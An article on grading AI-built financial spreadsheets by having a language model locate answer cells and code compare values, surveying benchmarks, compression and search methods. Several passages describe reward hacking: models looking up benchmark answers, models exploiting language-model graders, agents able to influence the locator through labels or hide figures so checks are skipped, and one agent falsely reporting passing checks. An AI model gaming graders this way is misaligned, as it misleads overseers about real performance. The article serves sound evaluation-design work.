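# Using a language model to find the answer cell when grading spreadsheets by code

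## How spreadsheet grading works and why the answer cell has to be found

Spreadsheet grading means scoring a finished spreadsheet against the task it was made for. Managers and teachers do this by eye, but AI developers need to automate it because they now give language models whole business tasks, such as valuing a company or planning its cash, and get complete spreadsheets back. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) has 103 such tasks, each of which would take a human expert at least five hours.

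Much of the grade usually depends on a few numbers. Code can compare two numbers once someone specifies which cell to read. But if the AI system chose its own layout, the person who built the grader can't know the cell in advance. One solution is to have a language model find the cell and then have code compare the numbers.

### What is inside a spreadsheet file

A workbook is a spreadsheet file containing one or more sheets, each a grid of cells. A column letter and a row number identify a cell, such as D18. Every sheet has its own D18, so a full address adds the sheet's name, as in Valuation!D18.

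A cell holds text, a typed number or a formula, which is a calculation that can use other cells, including cells on other sheets. In an example from Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, cells A1 to A5 hold the numbers 1 to 5, and A6 holds the formula SUM(A1:A5). For A6, the file stores both the text of the formula and 15, the result from the last time a program calculated it. Storing the result lets the workbook open faster, but it is optional. If a file stores only the formula, the program that opens it has to calculate the result.

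That option causes trouble for graders, because grading code often reads the file directly without starting Excel. According to openpyxl's *Simple usage*, the introductory manual for a popular Python library, the code can read either the formula or the value stored when Excel last read the sheet. Agents often write workbooks with the same library, as the spreadsheet agent in *SheetAlign* (2026) does. Because openpyxl doesn't calculate formulas, a formula in such a workbook can have no stored result, and the grading code reads an empty cell where a person using Excel sees 15. A stored result can also be out of date. If a script changes A1 from 1 to 10 and leaves the rest of the file alone, the stored result in A6 is still 15 when the correct total is 24.

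The remedy is to recalculate the workbook, running every formula again in a spreadsheet engine before reading any values. Vals AI first recalculates each submission in Microsoft Excel itself. Recalculation also exposes formulas that never worked. In *MBABench-2.0*, a benchmark of 101 financial workbooks that agents build from scratch, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) found files whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors when recalculated. Excel shows this error when it doesn't recognise a name in a formula. Technical failures like these, together with workbooks that left every answer cell blank, made up 15% of the attempts that failed on numerical accuracy.

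### Graders, rewards and reward hacking

A grader scores a piece of work. OpenAI's *Graders*, written for a service the company is now retiring, describes a grader that compares a model's answer with a reference answer and returns a number from 0 to 1. Either ordinary code or a second language model can make the comparison.

A grader's score can be used to measure a model, as in a benchmark, or to train it, as in reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a training loop in which the system samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A grading error in a benchmark only makes the reported result wrong, but in training it also changes what the model learns.

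Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked 18 people at startups and AI labs how this training works. They define an environment as the set of actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, and a task as a prompt together with a grader. In one of their examples, the model must build a pivot table (an automatic summary) of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the output with a reference solution. An environment like that can support hundreds of tasks, so a weakness in how its graders find answers is likely to turn up hundreds of times.

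Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in this kind of office work, including spreadsheets. The main use was training, and one startup employee estimated that there were perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks. Tasks typically sold for $200 to $2,000 each, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a lab then spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training. On those figures, a task with a bad grader wastes more money on computing than it cost to buy.

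The interviews also explain how a grader that fails good work harms training. These training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt passes. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. A grader that rejects correct workbooks because of where they put the answer can reduce the pass rate on a solvable task to zero. If it rejects only some of them, the result may be worse, because it then rewards the model for guessing the expected cell.

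The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about the opposite fault, a high score for bad work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that most training measures are proxies. Passing unit tests stands in for working code, and user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. Reward hacking is a strategy that scores highly on the proxy but is not the behaviour the designers wanted. One interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Another said that it takes many rounds of revision to get a grader to meet that requirement.

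Sources differ somewhat on how bad the problem is now. Barber and Denain note that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the preceding year. Rogero reported in September 2026 that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. Both could be true if the hacks are rarer and harder to spot.

This happens on benchmarks too. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using their search tools to look up benchmark answers. Blocking the website that hosted many of the answers cut the models' performance by about 15%. OpenAI warns that a model in training sometimes learns to exploit the weaknesses of a grader that is itself a language model. It suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, since a model that has hacked its grader scores well with the grader and badly with the experts. This risk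 is a major reason not to let a language model give the verdict when grading only requires checking whether two numbers agree.

### One correct figure in two places

Enterprise value is the worth of a company's whole business to lenders and shareholders combined. To get equity value, the shareholders' part, an analyst subtracts debt and similar obligations and adds cash and investments. Poeltl and colleagues list this step, the enterprise-to-equity bridge, among the stages of a company valuation.

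In an invented example, two agents receive the same brief and both do the arithmetic correctly. The business is worth $412.6 million, and subtracting $90.0 million of debt and adding $30.0 million of cash gives an equity value of $352.6 million. The first agent works everything out on one sheet, while the second puts its main results on a separate summary sheet.

| Address | First workbook | Second workbook |
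|---|---|---|
| Valuation!D18 | 412.6 (enterprise value) | 90.0 (debt) |
| Valuation!D21 | 352.6 (equity value) | 30.0 (cash) |
| Summary!C7 | no such sheet | 412.6 (enterprise value) |

The grader's author has a reference value of 412.6, which is the figure believed to be correct, and a tolerance of, say, 0.1, which is the largest difference that still passes. If the code always reads Valuation!D18, the first workbook passes. The second fails because the code compares a debt of 90.0 with 412.6. This is a false fail, meaning that a correct figure is marked wrong. The brief didn't specify where to put enterprise value, so the second agent did nothing wrong.

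Many benchmarks avoid having to find the answer cell by fixing its location in advance. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) starts from finished workbooks and removes parts of them, so the cells to compare are known from the start. In one task from HUD's *SheetBench 50*, the agent must put its count of unique customers in cell A1 of a sheet called ANSWER. Other benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which both inspects the spreadsheet and decides whether it passes.

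Code could search the whole workbook for 412.6, but a match somewhere in a large workbook proves very little. The reference solutions in *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of financial tasks, average about 58,000 cells, with a median near 2,600. Among that many numbers, some will fall within tolerance by chance, and an agent that listed a wide range of candidate values on a spare sheet would pass every time.

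Searching for the label is only slightly better. Modellers label the same figure differently, such as "Enterprise value", "EV" or "Firm value", and the row next to the label may hold five years of figures for each of three scenarios. Working out which of those fifteen numbers is the answer takes some understanding of the surrounding headings and layout, which language models are fairly good at, unlike simple search code.

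### The two-step pipeline

The design therefore has a finding step and a checking step. Written out in full, for the second agent's workbook, it runs like this:

1. **Target.** The task's author defines the figure by metric, period, scenario and unit: enterprise value, at 31 December 2026, base case, in millions of dollars. The reference value and the tolerance stay with the code.
2. **Locator.** A language model receives the definition of the target and a view of the workbook. Its only job is to find the cell.
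3. **Address.** The locator returns Summary!C7. If it finds no suitable cell, or cannot choose between several, it abstains.
4. **Recalculation.** A spreadsheet engine runs all the formulas again. This changes values but does not move cells, so the address still holds. A builder may also want to recalculate before step 2, so that the locator does not search a sheet full of blanks.
5. **Value check.** Code reads the number at the address and compares it with the reference value.
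6. **Score.** The code records a pass or a fail, and combines it with the results for any other targets.

The figure passes the value check if |*v*(*a*) − *r*| ≤ *t*, where *a* is the address, *v*(*a*) is the number there after recalculation, *r* is the reference value and *t* is the tolerance. Here the difference is zero, so the second agent gets its credit.

One advantage of having the model find the answer cell and code grade it is that the model cannot declare a pass. The code accepts only a cell address from the model, so confident notes in a workbook about its own accuracy can't lead the model to pass it. Such notes could influence a model used as a judge, because a judge's output is the verdict.

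Second, the comparison is repeatable. The same workbook, address, reference value and tolerance give the same result on every run, provided the workbook has no formulas whose values change by themselves, such as one that returns today's date. If the grader records the addresses, anyone who disputes a score can check the cell.

Neither of these covers the choice of cell, which a model still makes. The locator might return Summary!C7 on one run and the cell with equity value on the next, so the same workbook would pass and then fail. The pipeline as a whole is therefore not deterministic, even though its last steps are. The agent being graded also wrote every label the locator relies on, so the agent has a way to influence the search.

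Moving the choice into code would not make it safe either. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a grader for data-analysis agents that answer in prose. Keyword-matching code, with no language model involved, extracts a candidate number from the answer, and a second piece of code tests it. The extraction sometimes picked up a confidence level such as 0.05, or a position in a list, instead of the answer. The test then ran as designed on the wrong number. That result is about text rather than cells, but a mislocation, where the locator returns a cell that doesn't hold the target, also causes the grader to test the wrong value.

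Small error rates add up when a task has many targets. One task in *MBABench-2.0* asks 130 questions, and a single wrong answer fails the accuracy criterion. Poeltl and colleagues need no locator, because their agents fill in answers on a fixed questions tab. If a grader did use a locator on a task of that size, and it found the right cell 99% of the time with independent errors, a workbook with every figure correct would pass with probability 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%. Real errors probably cluster in workbooks with confusing layouts, which would raise the pass rate somewhat, but 99% is a generous assumption until someone measures it.

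Even if the locator always finds the right cell, checking the value only confirms the number, not how it was calculated. Yen and colleagues describe an agent that had to add up the last four quarters but used a window that was off by one quarter. It still reached the expected value because the quarterly numbers were so close together. Their judge caught the mistake, but a value check would have passed it.

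## Deciding whether a locator is needed

A locator adds a language model's mistakes to a check that code could otherwise do alone, so it is worth using only where simpler ways of getting the figure fail. The four main alternatives are providing a template with fixed cells, telling the agent in the brief where to report its answers, having code search for the figure's label, and having a judge both find the figure and decide whether it is right.

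| Method | Cost | What the agent has to do | Typical wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with fixed cells | Hours of expert time per task; grading is nearly free | Keep the supplied layout | False fail when a figure is one row or column off |
| Answer sheet, named cell or machine-readable file | A few lines in the brief; grading is nearly free | Report each answer in the required place | False fail when the answer is missing; false pass when the agent typed in a number its own model doesn't produce |
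| Label matching by code | Programming time, and more for each unfamiliar layout | Use labels the code recognises | A missed row, which causes a false fail or a check that never runs |
| Locator and value check | One or more model calls per workbook, plus an audit | Label the figure well enough to find | Mislocation, usually ending in a false fail |
| Judge | Often many model calls per workbook, plus an audit | Label the figure well enough to find | A lenient verdict, so a false pass |

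### Supplying the layout

The surest way to know where a figure will be is to give the agent a workbook that already has a place for it. Vals AI does this in one of the two versions of each task in its Excel Modeling Benchmark. A financial expert builds a complete workbook, and removing all its values and formulas leaves a template for the agent to fill in. The score is the share of graded cells whose values match the expert's.

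In the other version, the agent gets the same instructions but no template. A judge then inspects the workbook and passes or fails each item on a rubric. The results here come from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which used GPT 5.4 Mini as the judge. Version 1.1 has since replaced version 1.0 and uses GPT-6 Luna.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% with the template and 72.6% from scratch, while Grok 4.5 scored 38.3% and 67.3%. The gap between the two models was 42.5 points with the template and 5.3 without it. Vals AI attributes the general pattern to what is graded: from-scratch scores measure the financial content, while template scores also require a matching structure.

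Layout probably explains some of the gap, but the two versions also count different things. The from-scratch rubric covers formulas and presentation as well as numbers, and a formula passes if it points at the right input cells, even when the inputs are wrong. Grok 4.5 passed 85% of the formula checks but only 60% of the numerical ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% and 64%. On numbers alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 17 points lower without the template, rather than 8, and Grok 4.5 scores 22 points higher, rather than 29. Even this comparison is rough, because the rubric and the template don't cover the same set of figures, and a model decides the rubric checks.

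The from-scratch version isn't evidence about locators either, because Vals AI doesn't explain publicly how its judge finds the cells it checks. One sample check gives a group of customers, a date and the recurring revenue the workbook should show for them, $24,640. A builder could give the group and the date to a locator and keep the $24,640 in the code. A judge that receives the whole check can search for the number instead of the customers, and might find it in an irrelevant cell.

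In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, agents complete partly finished workbooks. The benchmark gets its list of fixed cells, which averages 594 per task, by comparing the starting workbook with a golden file, the finished version that experts consider correct. The instructions also help the agent know where figures belong. For example, one instruction on the SpreadsheetBench website is to calculate terminal value in the Valuation sheet. A vision model judges charts, which have no such list of cells.

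The other tasks have two scores. One is the share of target cells with the right value. The other gives credit only if every cell in the workbook matches the golden file, including cells the agent should have left alone. On the financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, got 89.7% of target cells right but only 34% of whole workbooks. Much of that difference is to be expected when a task has more than 1,100 cells to change. But a whole-file comparison would also fail an agent for adding a harmless note in an empty cell, so it is a poor choice for anyone who only wants to know whether the valuation is right.

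Building *SpreadsheetBench 2* took more than 1,500 hours of expert work for 321 tasks, or nearly five hours each. Two other experts had to solve each task independently, and the experts revised the task until the solutions agreed. A locator wouldn't save all of this work, since its value check still needs trusted reference values. The bigger objection to templates is that they change the task. An agent that fills in a template doesn't have to decide which sheets a valuation needs or how to arrange them, and those decisions are a large part of what some benchmarks are meant to test.

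### Telling the agent where to report

A lighter option is to let the agent build what it likes but report its answers somewhere predictable, such as an answer sheet or a named cell. Excel lets an author attach a name such as EnterpriseValue to a cell, and the name still refers to the same cell after someone inserts rows above it. The agent could also write its answers to a separate file that code can read.

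*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly demanding version of this in GAUGE, a benchmark of 196 company valuations. The agent has to deliver a workbook with eleven named sheets, including Income_Statement, Balance_Sheet, WACC and DCF, and a clearly labelled share price. It also writes a short memo and a machine-readable file that lists each key assumption with its value and source. In one submission, the file lists the discount rate as 0.0885 and its source as WACC!B19.

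In GAUGE, the graded agent supplies the cell addresses that a locator would otherwise have to find, so code can go straight to those cells and compare their values. The code also caps the total score at 50 out of 100 if an address names a missing sheet or an empty cell.

The weakness is that agents don't always comply. Of the 1,011 valid workbooks that agents produced in GAUGE's main test, 182 (18%) had no assumptions file in the required place. A grader that read only that file would have failed all 182, whatever the workbooks contained.

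A reported answer can also disagree with the workbook. One agent's memo on Verizon valued the shares at roughly $35 to $42, while the labelled cell in its workbook held $108.57. The brief should specify in advance which one the grader treats as the answer. Poeltl and colleagues describe a related fault in *MBABench-2.0*, where some coding agents often typed in their summary of results instead of using formulas, so the figures won't update when someone changes an assumption. A brief that requires an answer sheet should therefore require formulas on it, and code should check for them.

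Even so, asking for the answer in a named cell is usually the best choice for a new benchmark. It adds a sentence or two to the prompt, and an agent that can build a valuation can normally copy a result to a named cell. I would be more careful in training, where a model rewarded thousands of times for adding an ANSWER sheet might start adding one to real users' workbooks.

### Matching labels with code

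GAUGE also gives some idea of how well ordinary code can find figures, since code settles 54% of its scored results. After recalculating the workbook, the code looks for rows by their labels and tests, for example, whether assets equal liabilities plus equity in every forecast year. The search is easier than in an arbitrary workbook because GAUGE requires particular sheet names.

Code that finds rows by their labels can fail badly when the labels break. An agent running Step 3.7 Flash built a valuation of the retailer TJX, fixed two errors in its own script and printed a message that all its final checks had passed. When the grader recalculated the workbook, the row labels turned into the Excel error #VALUE!. The grading code could no longer find the rows of the income statement, balance sheet or cash flow statement, so the workbook failed 13 of 22 hard checks and the code-graded part of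 its score fell to 25 out of 100.

The agent deserved to lose marks, because nobody could use a balance sheet whose rows are all labelled #VALUE!. But the 13 failures mostly repeat one fault, and they are weak evidence about whether the numbers were right. A language model might have identified the rows from their order and formulas, though Lu and colleagues don't test that.

Professional workbooks also caused problems. GAUGE has gates that cap the score for serious faults such as an unbalanced balance sheet. Lu and colleagues originally wanted twelve models built by brokers to pass without triggering any gates, but the models did trigger them. Some had broken links to data terminals or assumptions typed in by hand, and some put several statements on one sheet, which made the row matching fail. The team kept the gates unchanged and validated the code on workbooks that follow the required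 layout.

That is fair to agents that have read the contract, but it would be a bad way to grade workbooks that people made for their own purposes. Even people who know the contract sometimes break it. Twelve senior analysts who did GAUGE tasks averaged 88.3, above the best agent's 53.4, but they triggered gates on 17% of their attempts, compared with 10% for the agent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the gates measuring compliance with the layout, which generated files can follow more exactly than handmade ones.

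A missed label doesn't always lower the agent's score. An audit of GAUGE found that faulty workbooks passed some checks, and the fixes included a broader label matcher for the balance sheet. For a few figures, such as the discount rate, the grader drops the check if it can't find the value. This avoids penalizing an agent for the grader's failure, but an agent with a bad discount rate would score better by making it hard to find.

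### Leaving the remainder to a model

Code and a model can share the work. Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, grade written answers to questions about investment-fund spreadsheets, and they try rules before they use a model:

1. Strict rules extract the answer and compare it with the expected one, allowing numbers to differ by 2.5%. These settle about 25% of answers.
2. Looser rules accept any number in the text that is within 5%, or a close match between strings. These settle about another 25%.
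3. A language model receives the expected and actual answers and gives a verdict. This settles about 48%.

The remaining answers are missing because some of the spreadsheets didn't fit in one older model's input. Lists needed the locator most often, at 73%, compared with 26% for names, dates and yes-or-no answers. Two models checked every answer that reached the last stage, and people resolved the 6.9% on which the models disagreed.

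This cascade reads prose and uses its model as a judge, but it suggests that putting rules first may still leave half the work for the model. The looser rules can also match an irrelevant number by chance, as can a search of a whole workbook. For workbooks, a safer cascade would accept a label match only when the code finds exactly one candidate, and would send every other case to a locator that returns an address.

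A short search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no published description of a grader that first locates the answer cell and then checks its value as a separate step. Such a grader may well exist, particularly inside companies that sell training environments. Ravnik and colleagues argue that reliable extraction from financial spreadsheets will probably need systems that separate understanding the document from calculating. This supports the general idea, but they didn't build such a grader.

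The closest published designs use judges. GAUGE's judge has to list the cells that determined its score, so it returns addresses, but it still assigns the score itself. *DUET* (2026) includes a prompt for a grader that compares an agent's output workbook with the input cell by cell, works out the expected answer itself where it can, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Comparing the two files helps narrow the search when the agent edited an existing workbook, but not when it created one from scratch.

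Running a locator needn't cost much. GAUGE gives its judge up to about 38,000 characters of each workbook, which is around 15,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), going by the largest file in *FinSheet-Bench*. Vals AI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10, so reading the workbook once costs about 0.15 cents with Luna and 15 cents with Fable. On a task with 130 targets, a separate call for each would cost about 20 cents with Luna and $20 with Fable. That $20 is more than the $15.93 Fable costs on average to do a whole task in the Excel Modeling Benchmark, so with an expensive model it is better to ask for many targets in one call.

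Judges tend to need more calls. GAUGE's judge scores 23 criteria and votes five times on each, which makes 115 calls per workbook and takes a median of nearly two minutes. The extra calls provide an opinion on method. The judge that caught the off-by-one quarter for Yen and colleagues also caught an agent that had calculated a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows outside Excel and pasted in the results. The results were correct, but the workbook was useless as a model.

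For a plain number, though, a judge adds risk and little benefit. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that their judge scored agents' financial models higher than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric. A locator can also be wrong, but its mistakes mostly cause correct answers to fail, since a wrong cell rarely holds the right number.

### A decision rule

Finding the answer cell helps only if the figure has one right answer. Many figures in finance don't, so the reference value may be only one analyst's opinion. Lu and colleagues graded different professionals' valuations of the same company against each other. In the median comparison, only a third of the figures fell within normal tolerances. None of the 14 pairs built from the same year's accounts agreed on the share price to within 10%.

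A builder can therefore work through the choices in this order:

1. If competent people could reach different figures from the same brief, don't compare with a single reference value. Use a range of acceptable values, or a judge for the reasoning.
2. If the task starts from an existing workbook or template, and the agent has no reason to move things, read the fixed cells.
3. If the agent builds its own workbook but the brief can include instructions for the grader's benefit, require an answer sheet or named cells with live formulas.
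4. If the workbooks already exist, or the brief has to read like a real client's request, try label matching. Accept a result only when there is exactly one match.
5. Use a locator for the figures that are left, provided that someone will check a sample of its addresses by hand. Without that check, a false fail looks just like a bad workbook.
6. Add a judge only for questions about method or presentation, and record its verdict separately from the value check.

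## Specifying the target and getting an address back

A locator needs a precise question. In *Teaching Coding Agents to do Spreadsheets*, Campos (2026), whose company Witan Labs builds spreadsheet tools for AI agents, explains why "What's the revenue?" is a bad one. It could mean gross or net revenue, for any quarter or year, and the cell could hold a typed input or a formula result.

Enterprise value causes the same trouble. Suppose an agent has built a valuation with four cells that a reader could take for the answer:

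| Address | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation!D18 | 1,236.4 | Base case, in USD millions |
| Valuation!E18 | 1,391.0 | Bull (optimistic) case, in USD millions |
| Summary!B4 | 1.2364 | Base case, in USD billions, linked to Valuation!D18 |
| Old!F9 | 1,310.2 | A stale figure from an earlier draft |

The target is the base-case figure in USD millions. The reference value is 1,240.0 and the tolerance is 2%, so any value from 1,215.2 to 1,264.8 passes. The agent got the valuation right, but only Valuation!D18 passes without conversion. The bull case is 12% too high, the stale figure is nearly 6% too high, and the summary figure is in billions, so it passes only if the code converts it to millions.

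### The target record

The target record is the full definition of one figure. It has a part for the locator and a part that stays with the code:

```json
{
  "for_locator": {
    "target_id": "ev_base",
    "metric": "Enterprise value",
    "synonyms": ["EV", "TEV", "Firm value"],
    "definition": "Value of the whole business to lenders and shareholders, before subtracting debt or adding cash",
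    "not_this": ["Equity value", "Terminal value"],
    "period": "At 31 December 2026",
    "scenario": "Base case",
    "unit": "USD millions; other scales are acceptable",
    "sign": "Positive",
    "which_cell": "The cell that calculates the figure, not a copy or link. Ignore superseded drafts."
  },
  "for_code_only": {
    "reference_value": 1240.0,
    "tolerance": "2%"
  }
}
```

The target's definition matters more than its list of synonyms. No list will cover every label an agent might invent, and a broad list causes mistakes of its own, because "Total value" could mean enterprise value in one workbook and equity value in another. Naming the figures that people confuse with the target also helps. For example, terminal value, the worth of all cash flows after the forecast ends, often sits a few rows above enterprise value and can be of similar size.

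The record should also distinguish a valuation date from a financial year. For sales or profit, it should give the last day of the period and its length, because "2026" might mean the year to December or the year to June.

Many financial models use one results column for all scenarios and a switch cell, where the user types 1 for the base case or 2 for the bull case, to choose between them. The correct address can therefore hold a number from the wrong scenario. If such workbooks are expected, the locator should also return the switch's address so that the code can check its setting before reading the result.

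The record should include the unit even though the code handles conversion, because the unit helps the locator identify the figure. The sign matters little for enterprise value but a lot for costs, because one modeller may enter capital spending as 90 and another as −90, both following normal conventions.

The last field specifies which cell to grade when several show the same figure. In the example, Summary!B4 links to Valuation!D18, so the two can differ only in scale. If the agent had typed the number into the summary instead, the two figures could differ. The grader's author could then defensibly choose the calculating cell, to test whether the spreadsheet model works, or the summary cell, to test what a client would read, but has to decide before seeing any results.

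An easy way to test a record is to give it to two people with the same workbook and see whether they pick the same cell, which they won't always do. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding Spreadsheets for Large Language Models*, wrote 307 questions about 64 spreadsheets, each answered by a cell address or a formula built from addresses. They tried to exclude ambiguous questions and had two more annotators check the answers. Agreement was high, at 0.846 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but people still disagreed about some cells in questions chosen for their clarity.

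### What the locator sees

The simplest view of a workbook is a full dump, which lists every cell's address and contents as text. For a locator, the contents should include the formula and its result. For example, the formula in Summary!B4 divides Valuation!D18 by 1,000, which shows that B4 is a copy of that value in billions.

Writing the address beside each cell saves the model from counting rows and columns, which language models do badly. *SheetBrain* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions about spreadsheets. Adding cell positions raised its system's accuracy from 63.3% to 75.0% with plain Markdown tables, and from 59.7% to 76.3% with HTML tables. Another HTML version, which marked rows and merged cells but gave no column positions, did just as well (76.7%). So a model can answer questions without exact addresses, but a locator needs them because it has to return an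 address.

The drawback of a dump is its size. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a sheet of 576 rows and 23 columns takes 61,240 tokens, or about 4.6 per cell. At that rate, the median reference workbook in *MBABench* would take about 12,000 tokens, and the mean would be about 270,000. Most workbooks therefore fit easily into a current model's input, but a few very large ones don't fit or cost too much to process.

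#### Compressing the workbook

Dong and colleagues designed the compression method that later papers call SpreadsheetLLM. It shrinks a sheet in three steps:

1. Find rows and columns that look like the edges of tables, and drop everything more than a few cells away from them.
2. List each distinct value once, followed by all the addresses where it appears, and leave out empty cells.
3. Replace runs of similar numbers with a description, such as "integers in A1 to B3".

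Compression shrinks the 61,240-token sheet to 708 tokens, and the average reduction on the test set is about 25-fold. The compressed sheet leaves out most of the numbers, so the method answers questions in two stages. The model first reads the compressed sheet and identifies the table that should contain the answer. It then reads that table uncompressed and returns the address of the answer, or a formula made of addresses.

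This is the closest published work to a locator, because the score depends on the addresses. On the 307 questions, GPT-4 scored 46.6% with the uncompressed sheet and 74.3% with compression, the two stages and extra training on finding tables. It chose the right region 97.4% of the time, so at least 23 of the 26 percentage points it lost came from picking the wrong cells inside the right region. Some questions needed arithmetic as well as a lookup, and GPT-4 is now very old, so 74.3% is a poor guide to how today's models would score. The pattern still suggests spending more effort on the last step, from table to cell, than on finding the right table.

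Two details of the method can cause a locator to make mistakes. After dropping rows and columns, the method renumbers the rest so that the coordinates run without gaps. An address in the compressed view can then point to a different cell in the real file, and code would read that cell without raising an error. Keeping the original addresses, or having code translate them back, prevents this. The method can also drop the row that matters. If "Enterprise value" sits in the middle of a long table, far from anything that looks like an edge, its label may be missing from the compressed view. A locator can therefore use the view to choose a region, but not to report that a figure is absent.

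#### Letting the model search

A builder can let the model search the workbook instead of preparing one view in advance. In *Beyond Rows to Reasoning*, Gulati, Sen and colleagues (2026) cut each workbook into rows, columns, rectangular blocks and images, and gave models five search tools. Each search takes a query in ordinary language and returns the ten best matches with their sheet names, coordinates and headers. Searches for rows or columns can also specify a row or column number. The model reads the results and searches again if it needs to, up to 50 times.

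Gulati and colleagues compared this with three simpler methods: a single search before answering, SpreadsheetLLM-style compression and a full dump. One set of 159 questions covered 30 business workbooks with nearly four million cells in total, and another had 298 questions, each about a single sheet. Human reviewers made the final decision on whether each answer was correct.

| Method | Large workbooks, GPT-5 | Large workbooks, GPT-4o | Single sheets, GPT-5 | Single sheets, GPT-4o |
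|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | 99% | 67% | 98% | 56% |
| One search | 73% | 49% | 87% | 77% |
| Compression | 18% | 6% | 90% | 78% |
| Full dump | not tested | not tested | 68% | 35% |

Compression did well on single sheets but very poorly on large workbooks. *From Rows to Reasoning* (Gulati et al., 2026), the earlier paper that introduced those workbooks and the single-search method, attributes this to compression's assumption that all the relevant data fits in one prompt. Some of the questions also needed images, which compression discards. The full dump did surprisingly badly, given that the sheets averaged only about 13,600 tokens. This is a reason not to paste in a whole sheet by default, though a dump with an address on every cell may do better than the one tested.

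Repeated search needs a capable model. GPT-4o did worse with it than with compression on single sheets, and Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller open model, fell from 73% to 30%. Token use also depends heavily on the model. On the large workbooks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 98%, but GPT-5.2 used about 20,000 tokens per question and Claude Opus 4.6 used about 463,000.

SheetBrain combines an overview with search. The model first reads a preview of up to 10,000 tokens, with cell positions and merged cells marked, and summarizes the workbook's structure. It then writes Python code to explore the file. Helper functions let it inspect a cell's value, formula and formatting, and search for text even when only part of it matches or the spacing differs. A final step checks the answer and has the model try again if something looks wrong.

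Wang and colleagues tested the system, running on GPT-4.1, on 69 hard tasks. It solved 20 of the 21 with complicated layouts and 18 of the 20 with several tables, but only 11 of the 20 with large sheets. GPT-4.1 alone solved one of the large-sheet tasks. Removing the search function cut overall accuracy from 79.1% to 73.1%, and removing the other helpers as well made no further difference. A text search that tolerates inexact matches is therefore probably the first tool to write when time is limited.

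The preview matters because a model working through code can misread a sheet's layout from the start. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, ChatGPT loaded the first five rows of a report, mistook their contents for the column headers and got the whole analysis wrong. A locator with code tools could make the same mistake on any sheet that opens with a title and a few notes.

Campos's team also moved to code, replacing about fifteen separate tools with a single one that runs JavaScript and keeps its variables between calls. The model could then combine several lookups in one step. Accuracy on the company's own benchmark rose from about 50% to 74%, and later to 92% after improvements to text search, formula tracing and the prompt. The tasks changed during this work, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one change.

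#### Describing formulas as well as values

Dong and colleagues' compression uses values and ignores formulas. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) uses both, describing a long column by its position, data type, formula and a few values from the top and bottom. Formulas are easy to summarise in relative notation, which replaces "C2 times D2" with "the cell two to the left times the cell one to the left". Every row of a calculated column then has the same formula, so one line can describe 900 cells.

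Cheng tried this on 50 tasks with GPT-4.1. The model read the description first and then asked for any cells it needed. In the 27 tasks that required more data, it asked for 77% fewer cells than it did without the description, and used 86% fewer tokens overall. The description also seemed to make answers more consistent. The plain method failed at least once in three runs on 22 tasks, and the new method succeeded all three times on 16 of those. But Cheng doesn't report how the new method did over three runs on the other 28 tasks, so we can't tell whether it was less reliable on any of them.

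Another limit for valuations is that the method looks for long vertical lists, while financial models usually run the years across the page, with formulas repeating from left to right. It also doesn't handle merged cells, which are common in headers. Cheng notes both limits, and the first looks simple to fix by scanning rows as well as columns.

#### Right answers and right addresses

Apart from Dong and colleagues' address scores, these results come from spreadsheet question answering, where a model gets credit for the right answer even if it can't say where it found it. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested answering and locating separately. For the location test, it gave models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked for the coordinates of the supporting cells. In the main comparison, small models with about four billion parameters answered 55% of questions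 correctly from Markdown tables but named the right cells only 26% of the time. With JSON, a data-exchange format, they also answered 55% correctly but named the right cells less than 1% of the time. They located cells best from images of the tables, at 34%.

In Markdown, these models found the right row 72% of the time but the right column only 30%. For a valuation, that could mean finding the enterprise value row but taking the number from the bull case column. Large current models are surely much better, and some of the questions were harder because they needed several cells at once. Still, the gap is a good reason not to expect a locator to match the 99% for repeated search.

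For any workbook under about 20,000 tokens, I would give the model a full dump with addresses and formulas, so that it can see everything in a single call. For larger files, I would give it a list of sheets, a short description of each, a text search and a way to read any range. In both cases, every piece of text should carry its original address.

### What the locator returns

For the running example, a good reply looks like this:

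```json
{
  "target_id": "ev_base",
  "status": "found",
  "sheet": "Valuation",
  "cell": "D18",
  "label_cell": "A18",
  "header_cell": "D4",
  "candidates": []
}
```

Here A18 contains "Enterprise value (USD m)" and D4 contains "Base case". The sheet and cell have separate fields because sheet names can contain spaces and punctuation, and Excel puts quotation marks around such names in a full address. The target's identifier matches each reply to its target when one call covers many figures.

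The reply leaves out the value because the code can read it exactly from the cell, while a model copying 1,236.4 might round it, drop a digit or substitute a more plausible number. The value isn't needed as a cross-check either, since the label and header cells can expose a slip of one column without giving the grader a second version of the number. If the reply gives E18 as the answer and D4 as its header, the columns don't match, and the code can reject the reply before it reads any value.

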